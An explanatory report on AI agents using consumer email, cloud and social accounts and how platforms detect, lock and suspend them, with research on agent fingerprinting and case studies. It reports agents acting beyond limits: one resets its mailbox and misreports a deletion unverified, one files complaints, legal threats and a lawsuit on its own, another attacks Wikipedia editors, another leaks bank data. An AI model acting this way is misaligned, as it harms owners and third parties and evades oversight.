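# AI Agents on Consumer Accounts and Platform Anti-Abuse Enforcement

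## What does it mean for an AI agent to run on a consumer account?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Many agents work through consumer accounts, which are the email, cloud-storage and social-media accounts that companies offer to individuals under standard public terms and without dedicated support. Companies designed these accounts for people, and the automated systems they use to stop spam, fraud, hijacking and forbidden automation can lock out both an agent and the person it works for.

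Mail programs and calendar apps have acted on people's accounts for decades. Newer agents differ because nobody scripts their steps in advance and they keep running unattended. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dates the mainstream adoption of such agents to early 2026 and the release of OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines. OpenClaw connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files, a command line and a scheduler. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a two-week trial of OpenClaw agents, explains that by default the scheduler wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, which may include replying to an email. If nothing needs the user's attention, the software suppresses the agent's report. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* points out that the user then sees nothing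 of what the agent read.

Commercial products work similarly. Grok Bot, which SpaceXAI released as a beta in August 2026, runs on a cloud computer, so its tasks continue after the user switches off their laptop, according to a report on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *马斯克旗下Grok Bot新增专属邮箱，AI助手开始拥有独立“联络点”* (2026).

A hypothetical pottery shop has one shopkeeper and no IT staff. She opened a Google Account years ago and has run the shop on it ever since. She installs OpenClaw on a spare computer, powers it with her ChatGPT subscription, and has the agent answer routine customer mail in Gmail, update the stock list and invoices in Google Drive, and post new pieces on the shop's social page, where she signs in with the same Google Account.

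### Who can stop what

The shopkeeper is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and can change or stop it. OpenAI is the model provider, the company that supplies the language model behind the agent. Google and the social network are account providers. The people the agent contacts are what Shapira and colleagues call non-owners, a term for anyone who deals with an agent but has no administrative authority over it.

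| Party | In the shop | Can stop | Cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The shopkeeper | The program itself, its instructions, its access to each account | Mail and posts that have already gone out |
| Model provider | OpenAI | The model's output, without which the agent can do nothing new | The operator's switch to another company's model |
| Account provider | Google; the social network | Its own account, one service at a time or all at once | The program on the spare computer, or its access to other companies' accounts |
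| People contacted | Customers, suppliers, followers | Messages to themselves, by blocking the sender | Anything else, except by complaining to one of the others |

Only the shopkeeper can stop everything at once, but she has less control than the table suggests. For an agent with a single trusted operator, OpenClaw's default settings allow commands to run on the machine without an approval prompt. The agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues could also rewrite their own instruction files. People who email the agent can influence what it does even though they have no authority over it. OpenClaw's developers write in their security guide that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

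One company can hold two of these roles. Google supplies both the Gemini models and Gmail, so a dispute over a customer's use of Gemini can affect the customer's email if Google acts against the whole account.

### Delegated accounts and agent-held accounts

The shop's agent works on a delegated account, which is a person's existing account that they have let an agent use. Customers who write to the shop get a reply from the address they already know. People commonly use Grok Bot this way too. *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta* (Godwin, 2026) reports that the bot can sign in to tools its user already has.

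The agent does everything under the shopkeeper's name, so any penalty falls on an account she needs for other things. Agents also tend to share access. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, retells a case from Business Insider in which Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, gave one agent read-only access to his personal bank accounts and told it to report only to him. He had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections. The banking agent posted his balance and savings in a company channel whose name was similar to his private channel's.

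An agent-held account is one opened for the agent's own use, under its own name or address. Shapira and colleagues encouraged their agents to set up mailboxes with the email service ProtonMail. This took a great deal of human help, although one agent got an email service working by itself over several hours. In October 2026, SpaceXAI made this setup unnecessary by issuing the addresses itself, as Hall (2026) describes in *Grok Bot just got its own email address*. 凤凰网 adds that the bot can use its address to register for services and contact businesses on the user's behalf.

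If the pottery shop's agent had used its own mailbox, a suspension of that mailbox would not have affected the shopkeeper's mail. OpenClaw's developers advise a similar separation for agents shared by a company's staff, with a dedicated machine that has its own browser profile and accounts and is not signed in to anyone's personal Google or Apple account. But the shop's customers would not yet be writing to a new address or recognize messages from it, and the agent would still need access to the old mailbox to see existing orders. The agent's account may also be a consumer account under the same standard terms as the ProtonMail mailboxes, so separation limits the damage from a suspension without making one less likely.

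### Three ways into an account

An agent can use a website as a person would, call an official interface with a credential made for software, or use a subscription login. The shop's agent does all three. It posts to the social page through a browser, reaches Gmail and Drive through Google's official interface, and accesses its model through the ChatGPT subscription. The routes differ in how much the account provider can see and how selectively the shopkeeper can withdraw access.

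The agent software operates the site through a browser, reading pages, clicking and typing. OpenClaw's documentation page *Browser login* recommends that the human sign in by hand, in a browser profile separate from the one for daily use, because automated logins often trigger anti-bot defences and can lock the account. The agent then works inside the open session. The social network receives page requests and posts from a browser logged in as the shopkeeper. Ordinary page requests don't indicate that software sent them, so the network has to infer this from behaviour and technical traces.

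An agent using the shopkeeper's session can do nearly everything she can. She can end the session by signing out, but she can't let the agent post while blocking it from deleting. If she gave it her password instead, she would have to change the password to be sure of ending its access. Google warns that a third party with the password has full access to the account. 1Password (2026), a password-manager company, says the password copies that agents save for later use are in places people no longer control. 1Password was launching a product to fix this, but its description is fair.

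An agent can also run on a person's messaging account. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw* connects the agent to WhatsApp through the linked-devices feature, which is meant to let a person use the same account on a second device. The agent takes the place of that device, and the operator can unlink it from the phone.

**Calling the official interface.** Many services offer an application programming interface, or API, through which software can request data and actions. Users usually grant software access to an API through OAuth. When the shopkeeper connects her agent to Gmail, the software sends her to Google's own site to sign in, so it never handles her password. Google shows her the permissions the software is requesting, such as reading and sending mail. If she agrees, Google issues an access token, a string of characters that the software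 attaches to each later request. Access tokens expire, and the software uses a second credential, the refresh token, to get new ones without asking her again.

Google sorts the access that outside software can request into three levels: seeing a basic profile (name, email address and picture), viewing and copying data, and managing data, which includes editing, creating and deleting it. An app with permission only for the calendar cannot open photos. For some data, the account holder can set access to expire after 30 or 180 days.

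Google therefore knows which registered app is calling, what permissions it has and which requests it makes. The shopkeeper can review each app on her account's linked-apps page and remove its access without changing her password or affecting other apps. The app keeps whatever it has already copied, though, and Google tells users that they may have to ask the app's developer to delete it. A token also doesn't restrict the purpose for which a permission is used, so permission to send mail covers both a reply to a customer and a thousand messages to strangers.

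An API key is similar to a token but simpler. It is a secret string that identifies a developer's account, which is usually billed by use. Operators mostly use keys for paid access to a model, and they can cancel one key without canceling the others.

**Using a subscription login.** Model providers sell access through flat-price monthly subscriptions, which have usage limits and are meant for people using the company's own apps, and through API keys, which are meant for developers. Agent software can sometimes run on a subscription. OpenClaw's *OAuth* explains that, to use a ChatGPT subscription, the operator signs in on OpenAI's site, and OpenClaw then stores the resulting tokens on the operator's machine and refreshes them as they expire. *OAuth* says that OpenAI explicitly supports this.

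Permission is less certain with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. OpenClaw can reuse an operator's existing login from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and OpenClaw's developers report that Anthropic staff told them such use "is allowed again". Yet Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page limits subscription logins to ordinary use of the company's own applications, forbids outside developers to route requests through a customer's plan, and reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice. In June 2026, Anthropic nonetheless acknowledged the practice in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, confirming that use through third-party apps still counted against subscription limits. An operator who reuses a Claude Code login therefore relies partly on a verbal assurance given to OpenClaw's developers, who themselves call an API key the safer option for serious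 use.

The model provider sees the subscriber's account and when and how much it is used. It may have trouble telling whose software is sending the requests, since the credential is the one its own apps use, and where OpenClaw runs Claude Code in the background, the requests do come from Anthropic's program. The operator can sign out in OpenClaw, which removes the saved login and cuts the agent off from the model but leaves its Gmail permission intact. Logins can also fail without any enforcement. Some providers cancel the old refresh token when they issue a new one, so a person who signs in to the same account from two programs may find that one of them has stopped working.

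### Why operators choose consumer accounts

Price is one reason. The shopkeeper already has a Google Account and a chat subscription, and an agent that checks the mail every half hour, day and night, could run up an unpredictable bill on an API key. Anthropic has narrowed the price gap a little by including monthly API credits in some of its plans since October 2026.

Speed is another reason to let an agent work through a browser, because the official route to Gmail can take an individual a lot of work to set up. Qualcomm (2026), a guide to connecting OpenClaw, has the user create a project in Google Cloud (Google's platform for developers), enable the relevant APIs and configure the OAuth permissions, and estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes. A shopkeeper who has never heard of Google Cloud may well give the agent a browser window instead, which is the route that gives Google the least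 information and her the least control.

Existing contacts also matter, for the same reasons that a new address is of little use to the shop. Sometimes a consumer account is the only way to get access. WhatsApp's official interface is for businesses, so a person who wants an agent to read a personal account has to link the agent as a device.

Business and developer accounts mainly add a way for software to connect under its own identity. Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail*, a guide to a workplace version of Claude, describes an agent that connects with its own credential rather than a person's. One option is a service account, which is created for a program. An administrator can then withdraw the agent's access without affecting any employee, and the account provider can see that the user is a program. Business and developer accounts usually also come with a contract and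 someone to call. However, a business account gives little protection if staff connect personal agents to it on their own. A worker can give an agent access to their work mailbox, calendar and files by clicking "Allow" once, and in most Microsoft 365 set-ups nothing prevents it, according to Heaton.

### What hangs on the shop's login

Suppose Google suspends the shopkeeper's whole account, not just Gmail. She loses her customer mail and her Drive files, including the stock list, the invoices and the only copy of a supplier's contract. The agent also loses access to both, because its tokens depend on the same account.

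The social page is on another company's service, but she logs in through Sign in with Google, so she never made a separate password for it. The same is true of the newsletter tool and the booking page for her weekend classes.

Other services depend on the mailbox less visibly. Her card processor, her wholesaler and the company that registers the shop's web address each have their own passwords, but they all send reset links to the Gmail address. Some also send a one-time code there when she signs in from a new device. She can keep using these services while she stays signed in and remembers her passwords, but any reset link will go to an inbox she cannot open. She will also miss the processor's warnings about unusual payments and any complaint from a customer who received something strange from the agent.

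The spare computer is still running, and OpenClaw keeps its session logs on that machine's disk, so the operator can read what the agent did before the suspension. The browser session on the social page may also still be open, in which case the agent can keep posting there even though she can no longer get in from her phone.

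## How do platforms decide that an account is automated or hijacked?

Account providers use software to score sign-ups, sign-ins, page requests and messages for signs of automation or theft. They cannot directly see the program behind the activity, a limit that *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes for web services in general. Providers name the kinds of evidence they use but seldom publish thresholds, which would help spammers as much as honest users. Much of the public detail comes from researchers who built their own websites and sent agents to them.

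### Signing up and signing in

The checks at sign-up mostly aim to stop people from opening accounts in bulk. Microsoft forbids creating accounts with programs, scripts or bots, and reusing the same details across several sign-ups. *Authenticity* (2025), X's policy on fake and automated accounts, lets each user run up to ten accounts for different purposes but bans getting around technical limits, such as the number of accounts per phone number. An agent that opened its own Outlook mailbox would break Microsoft's rule by signing up, even if it then used the mailbox only to reply to customers.

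Many sites also use a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that machine learning can now solve many of the older puzzles. Newer versions require a single click or no action from the user. Google's reCAPTCHA, for example, examines cursor movements, cookies, device history and browsing behaviour.

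At sign-in, the provider also has to judge whether the person is the account's owner. Google sometimes blocks a sign-in with the correct password because it does not recognize the device or location. It may instead ask for an extra step that a stranger with a stolen password would probably fail. Google can also refuse a sign-in through an outside program that provides too little information to verify the user. The shopkeeper's spare computer is a new device, and an agent on a rented cloud machine would usually be in a new location as well. She can complete the extra step herself, but only if she is awake when Google asks for it.

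GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, is unusual in publishing how many failed logins can lock an account. According to GitLab's *Locked, Blocked and Banned Accounts*, the limit is three within 24 hours for an account without two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password). The owner then needs a six-digit code sent by email, which is valid for an hour. A program that kept retrying an outdated password could reach the limit in seconds.

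### Traces of the device and browser

Every visit to a website leaves technical traces, and a combination distinctive enough to recognize a program or device is called a fingerprint. The site can check whether the visitor's internet address has a history of abuse. When the encrypted connection opens, the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of that list vary between programs. Each page request then names a browser, which may not match the other traces. Code on the page can also read details such as the screen size, installed fonts and time zone.

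Fayolle and colleagues tested how well these traces expose agents. Between January and May 2026 they ran nine decoy servers with different defences, including CAPTCHAs and some products from Cloudflare, a company that protects a large share of the world's websites. They sent 12 tools to the servers, six of them AI agents. Some agents got through every defence, but the researchers could still use fingerprints to tell all six from people and from one another. Features meant to disguise the automation often made it easier to spot.

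Browser fingerprints are less useful for detecting an agent that runs on its owner's machine. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found that three different agents produced the same fingerprint on the same Mac, because the fingerprint mostly reflected the Mac itself. Their human participants used other computers, so the data could not be used to measure how often a person and their own agent have similar fingerprints, which is the comparison that matters for a delegated account.

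### Behaviour on the page and over time

Agents and people also move around a page differently. Wang and colleagues asked 56 undergraduates to book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site, three times each, and had seven agents do the same tasks about 1,000 times per agent. People moved the mouse in a continuous path, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Some agents pasted text or filled in a field without any keystrokes, and those that typed did so faster and far more evenly than people.

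The researchers trained a classifier to tell the seven agents and the humans apart. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases caught. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone, over 0.99 using behaviour alone, and 1.0 using both. On a type of task missing from its training, the behaviour-only version scored between 0.63 and 0.80, and adding browser fingerprints raised the score above 0.93. In a separate test, the combined version came close to its best performance after about a minute of activity.

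Two other experiments also found large differences. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, used request timing, connection details and on-page behaviour to tell apart six agents, human visitors and traditional web crawlers with 100% accuracy. After only three page requests, when there was little behaviour to analyse, the F1 score was just over 0.6. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits by 12 people, six configurations of ordinary bots and three of agents. Their classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks that were not in the training data.

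These results probably overstate how well the technique works. The visitors followed set tasks on a test site, and the human samples were small. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates do not represent the full range of human behaviour. People who fill in forms with a password manager or control the computer by voice also enter text without typing it.

Defences in actual use can be much weaker. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which was in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably relied on the agent identifying itself. Large account providers may do better than a free tool, since Xu and Li expect companies with a lot of traffic to have an advantage in building such classifiers.

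An account provider can also review months of activity on the same account. X prohibits bulk unsolicited replies, near-identical posts, and following or unfollowing large numbers of accounts in a short time. Google's *Your account is disabled* warns users not to send content to strangers or to many people at once. According to its *California Terms of Service Report* for late 2023, X used both hand-written rules and machine-learning models to find violations, including an abuse model trained on past violations. Human reviewers checked some flagged content before X acted, and in other cases X acted automatically on the model's prediction.

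### Linked accounts and user reports

Platforms get some of their evidence from other accounts. X may ask an account holder for a phone number or email address, partly to identify people who run several accounts for abusive purposes. After suspending an account, X reserves the right to suspend any other account it believes the same person is using to get around the suspension. Google also forbids people to use additional accounts for something it has already prohibited.

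Links between accounts can expose those that would attract little attention individually. In August 2026, X announced it had found a network of about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Only about 200 of them were posting the newsmaking material against AI data centres.

The same method weakens the case for giving an agent its own account. If the shopkeeper opens a second account for the agent with her own phone number, on a computer she also uses, the provider has good reason to connect the two. If the provider suspends the agent's account and she keeps posting for the shop from her personal one, it may treat that as evasion.

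Users supply evidence too. When Gmail users mark messages as spam, Google's systems become more likely to classify the sender's later messages as spam. Google warns senders that even people who once agreed to receive mail may consider it unwanted. So if the shop's agent sends a reminder to 300 past customers and a few mark it as spam, the delivery of its ordinary replies could be affected. On X, reports of spammy or abusive behaviour can lead to a temporary lock. People can misuse reporting, and X prohibits filing false reports in large numbers.

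### The ladder of responses

A provider that suspects an account has several possible responses, from a brief test to permanent removal.

The mildest response is a challenge, which asks the user for proof. X locks accounts with suspicious levels of activity until the user supplies a phone number or solves a puzzle. In October 2026 it added a liveness check for accounts that its systems flag for what the company calls "unusual or automated-looking activity" (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). The user must send a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, and X planned to accept a wave of the hand in front of the camera as well (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026).

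A platform can leave an account open but limit its reach or features. X may hide the account's posts from search results and recommendations, or temporarily remove a feature such as direct messages. An operator can easily miss reduced reach because the agent can keep posting as before.

A **temporary lock** requires the account holder to do something, or wait, before using the account again. X drops a locked account from other users' follower counts while it waits for the holder to provide a phone number. Some locked-out Microsoft users see an option labelled "Let's prove you're human" when they sign in, while others have to submit a form, which a support agent reviews.

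Google's *SMTP relay spam policy in Gmail* gives an unusually specific timetable for suspension, though it covers organizations that send mail through Google's servers, not individuals. Google may first alert the organization to large amounts of spam. If an account is still sending spam after 24 hours, Google suspends it. The account still receives new messages, but its owner can't sign in or send anything. Google also reserves the right to disable an account for investigation, and to suspend a user from one product or from the entire Google Accounts system.

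X hides permanently suspended accounts and forbids their holders from opening new ones. Google reserves the right to terminate an account at any time and for any reason, with or without notice.

An account can skip some of these stages. X permanently suspends accounts for severe violations at first detection, though a first offence may otherwise lead only to a deleted post or a temporary lock.

### Why a permitted agent resembles both a bot and a thief

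The shop's agent looks like a spam bot because it runs every half hour through the night, answers similar questions in similar words, and can send a hundred messages while the shopkeeper writes one. It also looks like an account thief because it uses her login on an unfamiliar machine and reads through years of old mail, as a thief looking for bank details would.

Providers treat spam and account theft separately because a spammer is misusing their own account, while a thief is using someone else's. They want to restrict or remove a spammer's account, but when an account is stolen, they want to shut out the intruder and give it back. X's help page on suspensions lists spam and fake accounts under one heading and accounts at risk under another. X may suspend a hacked account until it can secure the account and restore it to its owner. Google tells some users that it has disabled their account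 "for your protection" and asks questions to verify their identity.

A liveness check establishes that a person is present, and a sign-in check establishes that the person is the account's owner. The shopkeeper can pass both, but neither shows whether she has let an agent use the account, so the agent may then resume the behaviour that got the account flagged.

What a platform suspects an agent of depends partly on how the agent connects. Access to Gmail through an OAuth token should look less like the use of a stolen password, but 300 identical messages still look like spam. An agent in a browser can be flagged for either reason. X lists sharing passwords, tokens or cookies with a potentially malicious outside app as one way an account becomes compromised. The shopkeeper shares the same things with an app she trusts, but X has no simple way to know that.

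### How small error rates produce many wrong flags

Even an accurate filter can flag many ordinary accounts by mistake. Consider a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its filter flags 95% of the abusive accounts and 0.5% of the ordinary ones, which produces 9,500 correct flags and 4,950 false positives. About 34% of all flags are therefore wrong, because ordinary accounts outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1.

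Now suppose that permitted agents run 20,000 of the ordinary accounts. Because these accounts behave somewhat like bots, the filter flags 30% of them.

| Invented group | Accounts | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 |
| Ordinary accounts run by permitted agents | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Ordinary accounts run by people | 970,000 | 0.5% | 4,850 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 20,350 |

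Of the 20,350 flags, 10,850 (about 53%) are now wrong. The filter catches abusers and wrongly flags people at the same rates as before. Agents run 2% of the ordinary accounts, but those accounts receive more than half of the wrong flags.

The platform could demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone. If the stricter filter flagged 0.1% of the accounts run by people, 10% of those run by permitted agents and 80% of the abusive ones, the share of flags that are wrong would fall to 27%, but the number of abusers who escape would rise from 500 to 2,000. How much either kind of error matters depends on what happens after a flag. A selfie check takes the shopkeeper a minute, but a suspension could close the shop's mailbox.

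The laboratory results don't establish the real error rate. Wang and colleagues had 546 sessions by human participants and held back a fifth of their data for testing, so the test set had roughly 109 human sessions. The combined classifier made no mistakes on them. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, zero errors in 109 trials is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%, and these sessions came from at most 56 people. An error rate that high would mean about 27,000 wrongly flagged accounts on the invented platform.

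### X's enforcement campaign in 2026

X has said more about its enforcement than most companies, largely through posts by its head of product, Nikita Bier. In February 2026 Bier warned that X was improving its detection of automation and could suspend accounts not operated by a human tapping on the screen, along with associated accounts (PiunikaWeb, 2026). He also told developers to hold off on connecting bots unless they used the official API. X's *Developer Agreement* also prohibits browser automation, which the shop's agent uses to post to the shop's social page. Later in February, X restricted automated replies through the API too.

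By 12 March, many users were complaining about suspensions for "inauthentic behaviors". Some said their accounts were private and that they hardly posted. Bier replied within two days that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for roughly 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99% of them.

The 99% is X's own figure for the share of accounts it restored, not an error rate. Without a total, nobody outside X can tell whether the remaining 1% was a dozen accounts or many thousands. The bug also can't explain every complaint. PiunikaWeb mentions a user with 249,000 followers whose account had been suspended for more than four months.

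Another wave of suspensions began around 3 April. Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) reports Bier's statement that X was identifying and suspending 208 bots per minute and that the number was rising. That rate is not evidence that X was suspending more accounts than before. According to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026*, X had told the UK Parliament that it suspended about 800 million accounts for manipulation and spam in 2024. That averages about 1,500 a minute, seven times the April rate, though the two figures may count different things, since Bier was talking about reply bots.

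In May, some users couldn't post or reply and got an error message that their request looked as if it "might be automated". The problem seemed to affect very active accounts, writes Cubbins, a reporter at PiunikaWeb. Bier was then promoting new measures against AI-generated replies, called "Iron Slopdome". Cubbins notes that the message is more than a decade old, so its appearance doesn't prove that the new measures caused the problem.

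In July, Bier announced that X had removed 42,000 accounts for automating replies with chatbots. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) describes the removals as part of an effort to favour human interaction. At the April pace, X would have suspended that many accounts in under three and a half hours. Bier's reason matters more to operators than the number, because his objection to using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" also covers an honest agent that answers comments on a shop's page while the owner sleeps.

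Bier said that most of the removed accounts posted generic commentary about AI to grow an audience and attract paid promotion, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, and X now needed 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method. Responding that fast leaves little time to test a filter on ordinary users first, which may help explain errors like the one in March. Search Engine Journal also quotes a user who received a spam notice, asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later.

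Funaki (2026), in *Xで偽装行為を理由に凍結祭りが発生、時間経過で解除の報告も（2026年9月）*, writes that X users again reported a surge of suspensions on 3 September, many on accounts that people use to trade merchandise. Some suspensions ended after a while without explanation, and X made no statement. Funaki suspects that an update to X's spam detection caused the surge. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports a similar problem at Meta, with mistaken deletions on Facebook and Instagram.

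The 208 suspensions a minute, the 42,000 removals, the 12-hour duration of the bug and the 99% reinstatement rate all come from X. These figures can't be used to calculate what share of ordinary accounts X flags by mistake, or what share of its suspensions is wrong. They also don't separate honest operators' agents from spammers' bots, so nobody outside the company can replace the invented 30% with a real number.

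## What has happened to agents running email, cloud and social accounts?

Most public knowledge about suspended agents comes from individual cases, usually reported by the person who lost the account. The company seldom comments.

### Opening a mailbox

Tom Zarebczan had Grok Bot create a Gmail account so he could test his own app. Google disabled the account on 21 August 2026, with a notice that it "might have been created by a computer program or bot." Perera's *How to Give Grok Bot Email Without Getting Banned by Google* quotes the notice and shows Zarebczan's X post about it.

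Perera writes for AgentMail, a company that sells mailboxes for agents and gains customers when people distrust Gmail. The post and Google's wording make the event believable, but Perera's advice that nobody should connect Grok Bot to Gmail needs more support. Google acted against an account that software had opened, and its notice concerned how the account was opened, not what it sent. This makes the case weak evidence about the risk to a mailbox that someone has owned for years, like the pottery shopkeeper's. Perera mentions one other person, Matt Shumer, who lost Gmail after using it with an agent, but doesn't explain what the agent did or what reason Google gave.

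Six months earlier, in a trial by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Ash couldn't set up an email account by itself. The researchers first spent considerable time setting up a browser for Ash, with help from Cursor, an AI programming assistant. Ash searched the web for email providers, and together they chose ProtonMail. Ash couldn't finish the registration, so the researchers stepped in. Logins then failed because the browser tool didn't work properly with ProtonMail's pages. The researchers switched to command-line mail programs, many of which had interactive menus that Ash handled badly, and Cursor helped with those too. Ash's first email arrived the next day.

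The researchers attribute the trouble mainly to Ash having no procedure for the whole task, though they also had to work around the provider's limitations. They don't identify which step of registration failed; it could have been a CAPTCHA or a confusing form. Grok Bot evidently did better with Gmail in August, although Zarebczan may have helped it. If agents can now get through sign-up, providers will more often have to decide whether to let them keep their accounts.

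Once Ash and the other agents had mailboxes, they answered routine messages themselves and referred unusual ones to their owners over Discord. Ash itself did the worst damage to a mailbox in the trial, after a researcher emailed it a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash's mail program had no delete command, so Ash offered several alternatives, including a reset of the entire account, and the researcher chose the reset. Ash disabled its own email client without properly verifying that the secret was gone. If an agent's mailbox stops working, it therefore makes sense to check the agent's logs before blaming the provider.

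### Suspended while reading mail

The next case involves Gmail's official API. In *Google Cloud suspension for “abusive activity” while using n8n (Gmail API only)*, CodeRider883 asked for help on the forum of n8n, a tool for linking apps into automated workflows. Google had sent two messages about suspending the user's Google Cloud project, which holds a developer's credentials and settings. It cited "abusive activities" and repeated violations of its terms.

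When an email with a certain subject line arrived, the n8n workflow downloaded the user's payslip from an online platform and filed the PDF in a document archive. The user sent no mail through it and used the Google Cloud account for nothing else. As described, the workflow contained no language model, so it was ordinary automation rather than an AI agent. It is still relevant because the shop's agent reaches Gmail through the same interface.

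Google cited the terms of Google Cloud "or" of whichever API the user was calling, and no specific rule appears in the part of the message the user quoted. People on the forum guessed that the cause was bulk sending, which the user ruled out, or a large volume of incoming mail triggering the workflow too often. Misuse of stolen project credentials or a false positive would also fit Google's wording. The user planned to appeal, but the thread ends without a result.

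Two people on Google's developer forum lost access to their Gmail accounts. In *My gmail account was blocked*, the first describes using Google AI Studio, Google's tool for building software based on its Gemini models, to make an app that used the Gmail API. Google blocked the developer's Gmail account and restored it after a support ticket. The developer only suspects that the app was the cause. The second person had the same problem, but Google rejected the appeal, saying the account had violated its policies.

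If that suspicion is right, automation trouble can spread from a developer project to the mailbox behind it. The n8n user mentions losing only the project. For the shopkeeper, one outcome would stop the agent and the other would also close the shop's mail. (Google's suspensions of people who connected outside agents to Antigravity, its AI programming tool, arose from a separate dispute over subscriptions.)

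### Meta locks out a customer of its own agent

Joe Thomas owns Kong Koatings, an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina that does all its marketing through Facebook ads. For some months, an agent built on Muse, Meta's AI, had been running parts of the business. Thomas called it Baby Mia, after his granddaughter. Among other things, it generated videos and posted them on the company's Facebook pages.

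In early November 2026, Meta disabled Thomas's pages. He was locked out for about a week, and new customer inquiries stopped. Koebler (2026) reports in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* that Meta's moderation system flagged the agent as a suspected hacker, while Thomas says Meta "detected my AI." The difference matters because Meta would have more reason to return a hijacked account than an automated one.

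Meta both supplied the agent and owned the platform, so it was better placed than any other company to find out whether Thomas had authorised the access. Its enforcement system either didn't have that information or didn't use it. It is unclear whether the agent worked through a browser or an official connection.

Baby Mia then tried to get the pages back. It emailed lawyers and journalists, including Koebler, who received four messages, three of them in his spam folder. It filed complaints with the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, and contacted the FBI, California's attorney general and the Better Business Bureau. It sent legal threats to Meta and a fax to the White House. It also arranged a call with the office of US Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina.

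Scott's office had Thomas sign a form allowing it to use his information to pursue the matter. The form lists "Baby Mia — AI assistant to Joe Thomas" as someone to keep informed. Someone from Meta then contacted Thomas, who regained access soon afterwards. The order of events suggests that the senator's staff got Meta to act, though one of the agent's many other messages might have reached someone who could help.

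The agent's campaign also led to a lawsuit against Meta, filed in Oconee County on 16 November. Thomas told Koebler that the agent had handled the whole case by itself. The complaint puts the lost work at $25,000 or more and demands $75,000. This is one of the better-documented cases because Koebler interviewed Thomas and obtained both the complaint and the senator's form. However, both documents rest on Thomas's side of the story, so they establish that he complained and sued, but not what triggered Meta's system or how much business he lost.

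Like Baby Mia, an agent named Tom protested against a ban. It published several blog posts complaining about Wikipedia's volunteer editors after they stopped it from contributing, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

### An agent locked out while its owner was not

A platform can also block the agent's computer without blocking the account's owner. In *Grok Bot X login lock, limit not lifting* (dreams1), a Grok Bot user reports that the agent kept opening X's login page on its cloud computer and submitting the account's username. X then limited logins from that computer. The owner could still sign in from a phone, but the agent's computer was still blocked more than a day later.

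X probably mistook the agent for a stranger guessing passwords. A staff member on the forum replied that the company knew about the problem and was tracking it. Several others in the thread described similar trouble, including another user's Grok Bot, which posted under its own name.

This is about the mildest form of enforcement for an operator. If X treated the shop's agent this way, the shopkeeper could still read her messages, delete a bad post and answer customers herself, whereas Thomas could do none of these things on his pages for a week.

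### ElizaOS and X

ElizaOS is open-source software for building agents, with a plug-in that lets them post on X. In June 2025, X suspended the project's account, which had 149,000 followers, and the account of its founder, Shaw Walters. The team expected to wait seven to ten days, based on earlier experience, according to a summary of the project's Discord discussions for 11 June (elizaOS, 2025). The accounts were still suspended about a month later.

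The public record of the case does not include X's own explanation. elizaOS's *Tackling Twitter Suspension with Resilient Community Solutions!* attributes the suspension to "API policy violations." Based on the team's purchase of official API access, the Discord summary suggests only that the trouble might have involved API use or scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). The developers also updated their plug-in to use X's $200-a-month plan.

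By mid-July, members were debating whether it was worth paying X between $50,000 and $600,000 a month to get the accounts back, according to a later summary from elizaOS (2025). Moderators said the team was trying to recover the original accounts instead of opening new ones. That was prudent because X reserves the right to suspend replacement accounts too.

On 27 August, Walters and his company, Eliza Labs, sued X in a federal court in California, alleging fraud and antitrust violations (Agraz, 2025, *Eliza Labs Sues X Corp, Alleging Fraud and Antitrust Violations*). They alleged that X had obtained technical information from Eliza Labs, cut it off from users and launched competing products. They also alleged that X had used the suspension to push them into buying an extremely expensive developer licence they did not need, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs' litigation over alleged monopolistic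 conduct regarding AI agents software*.

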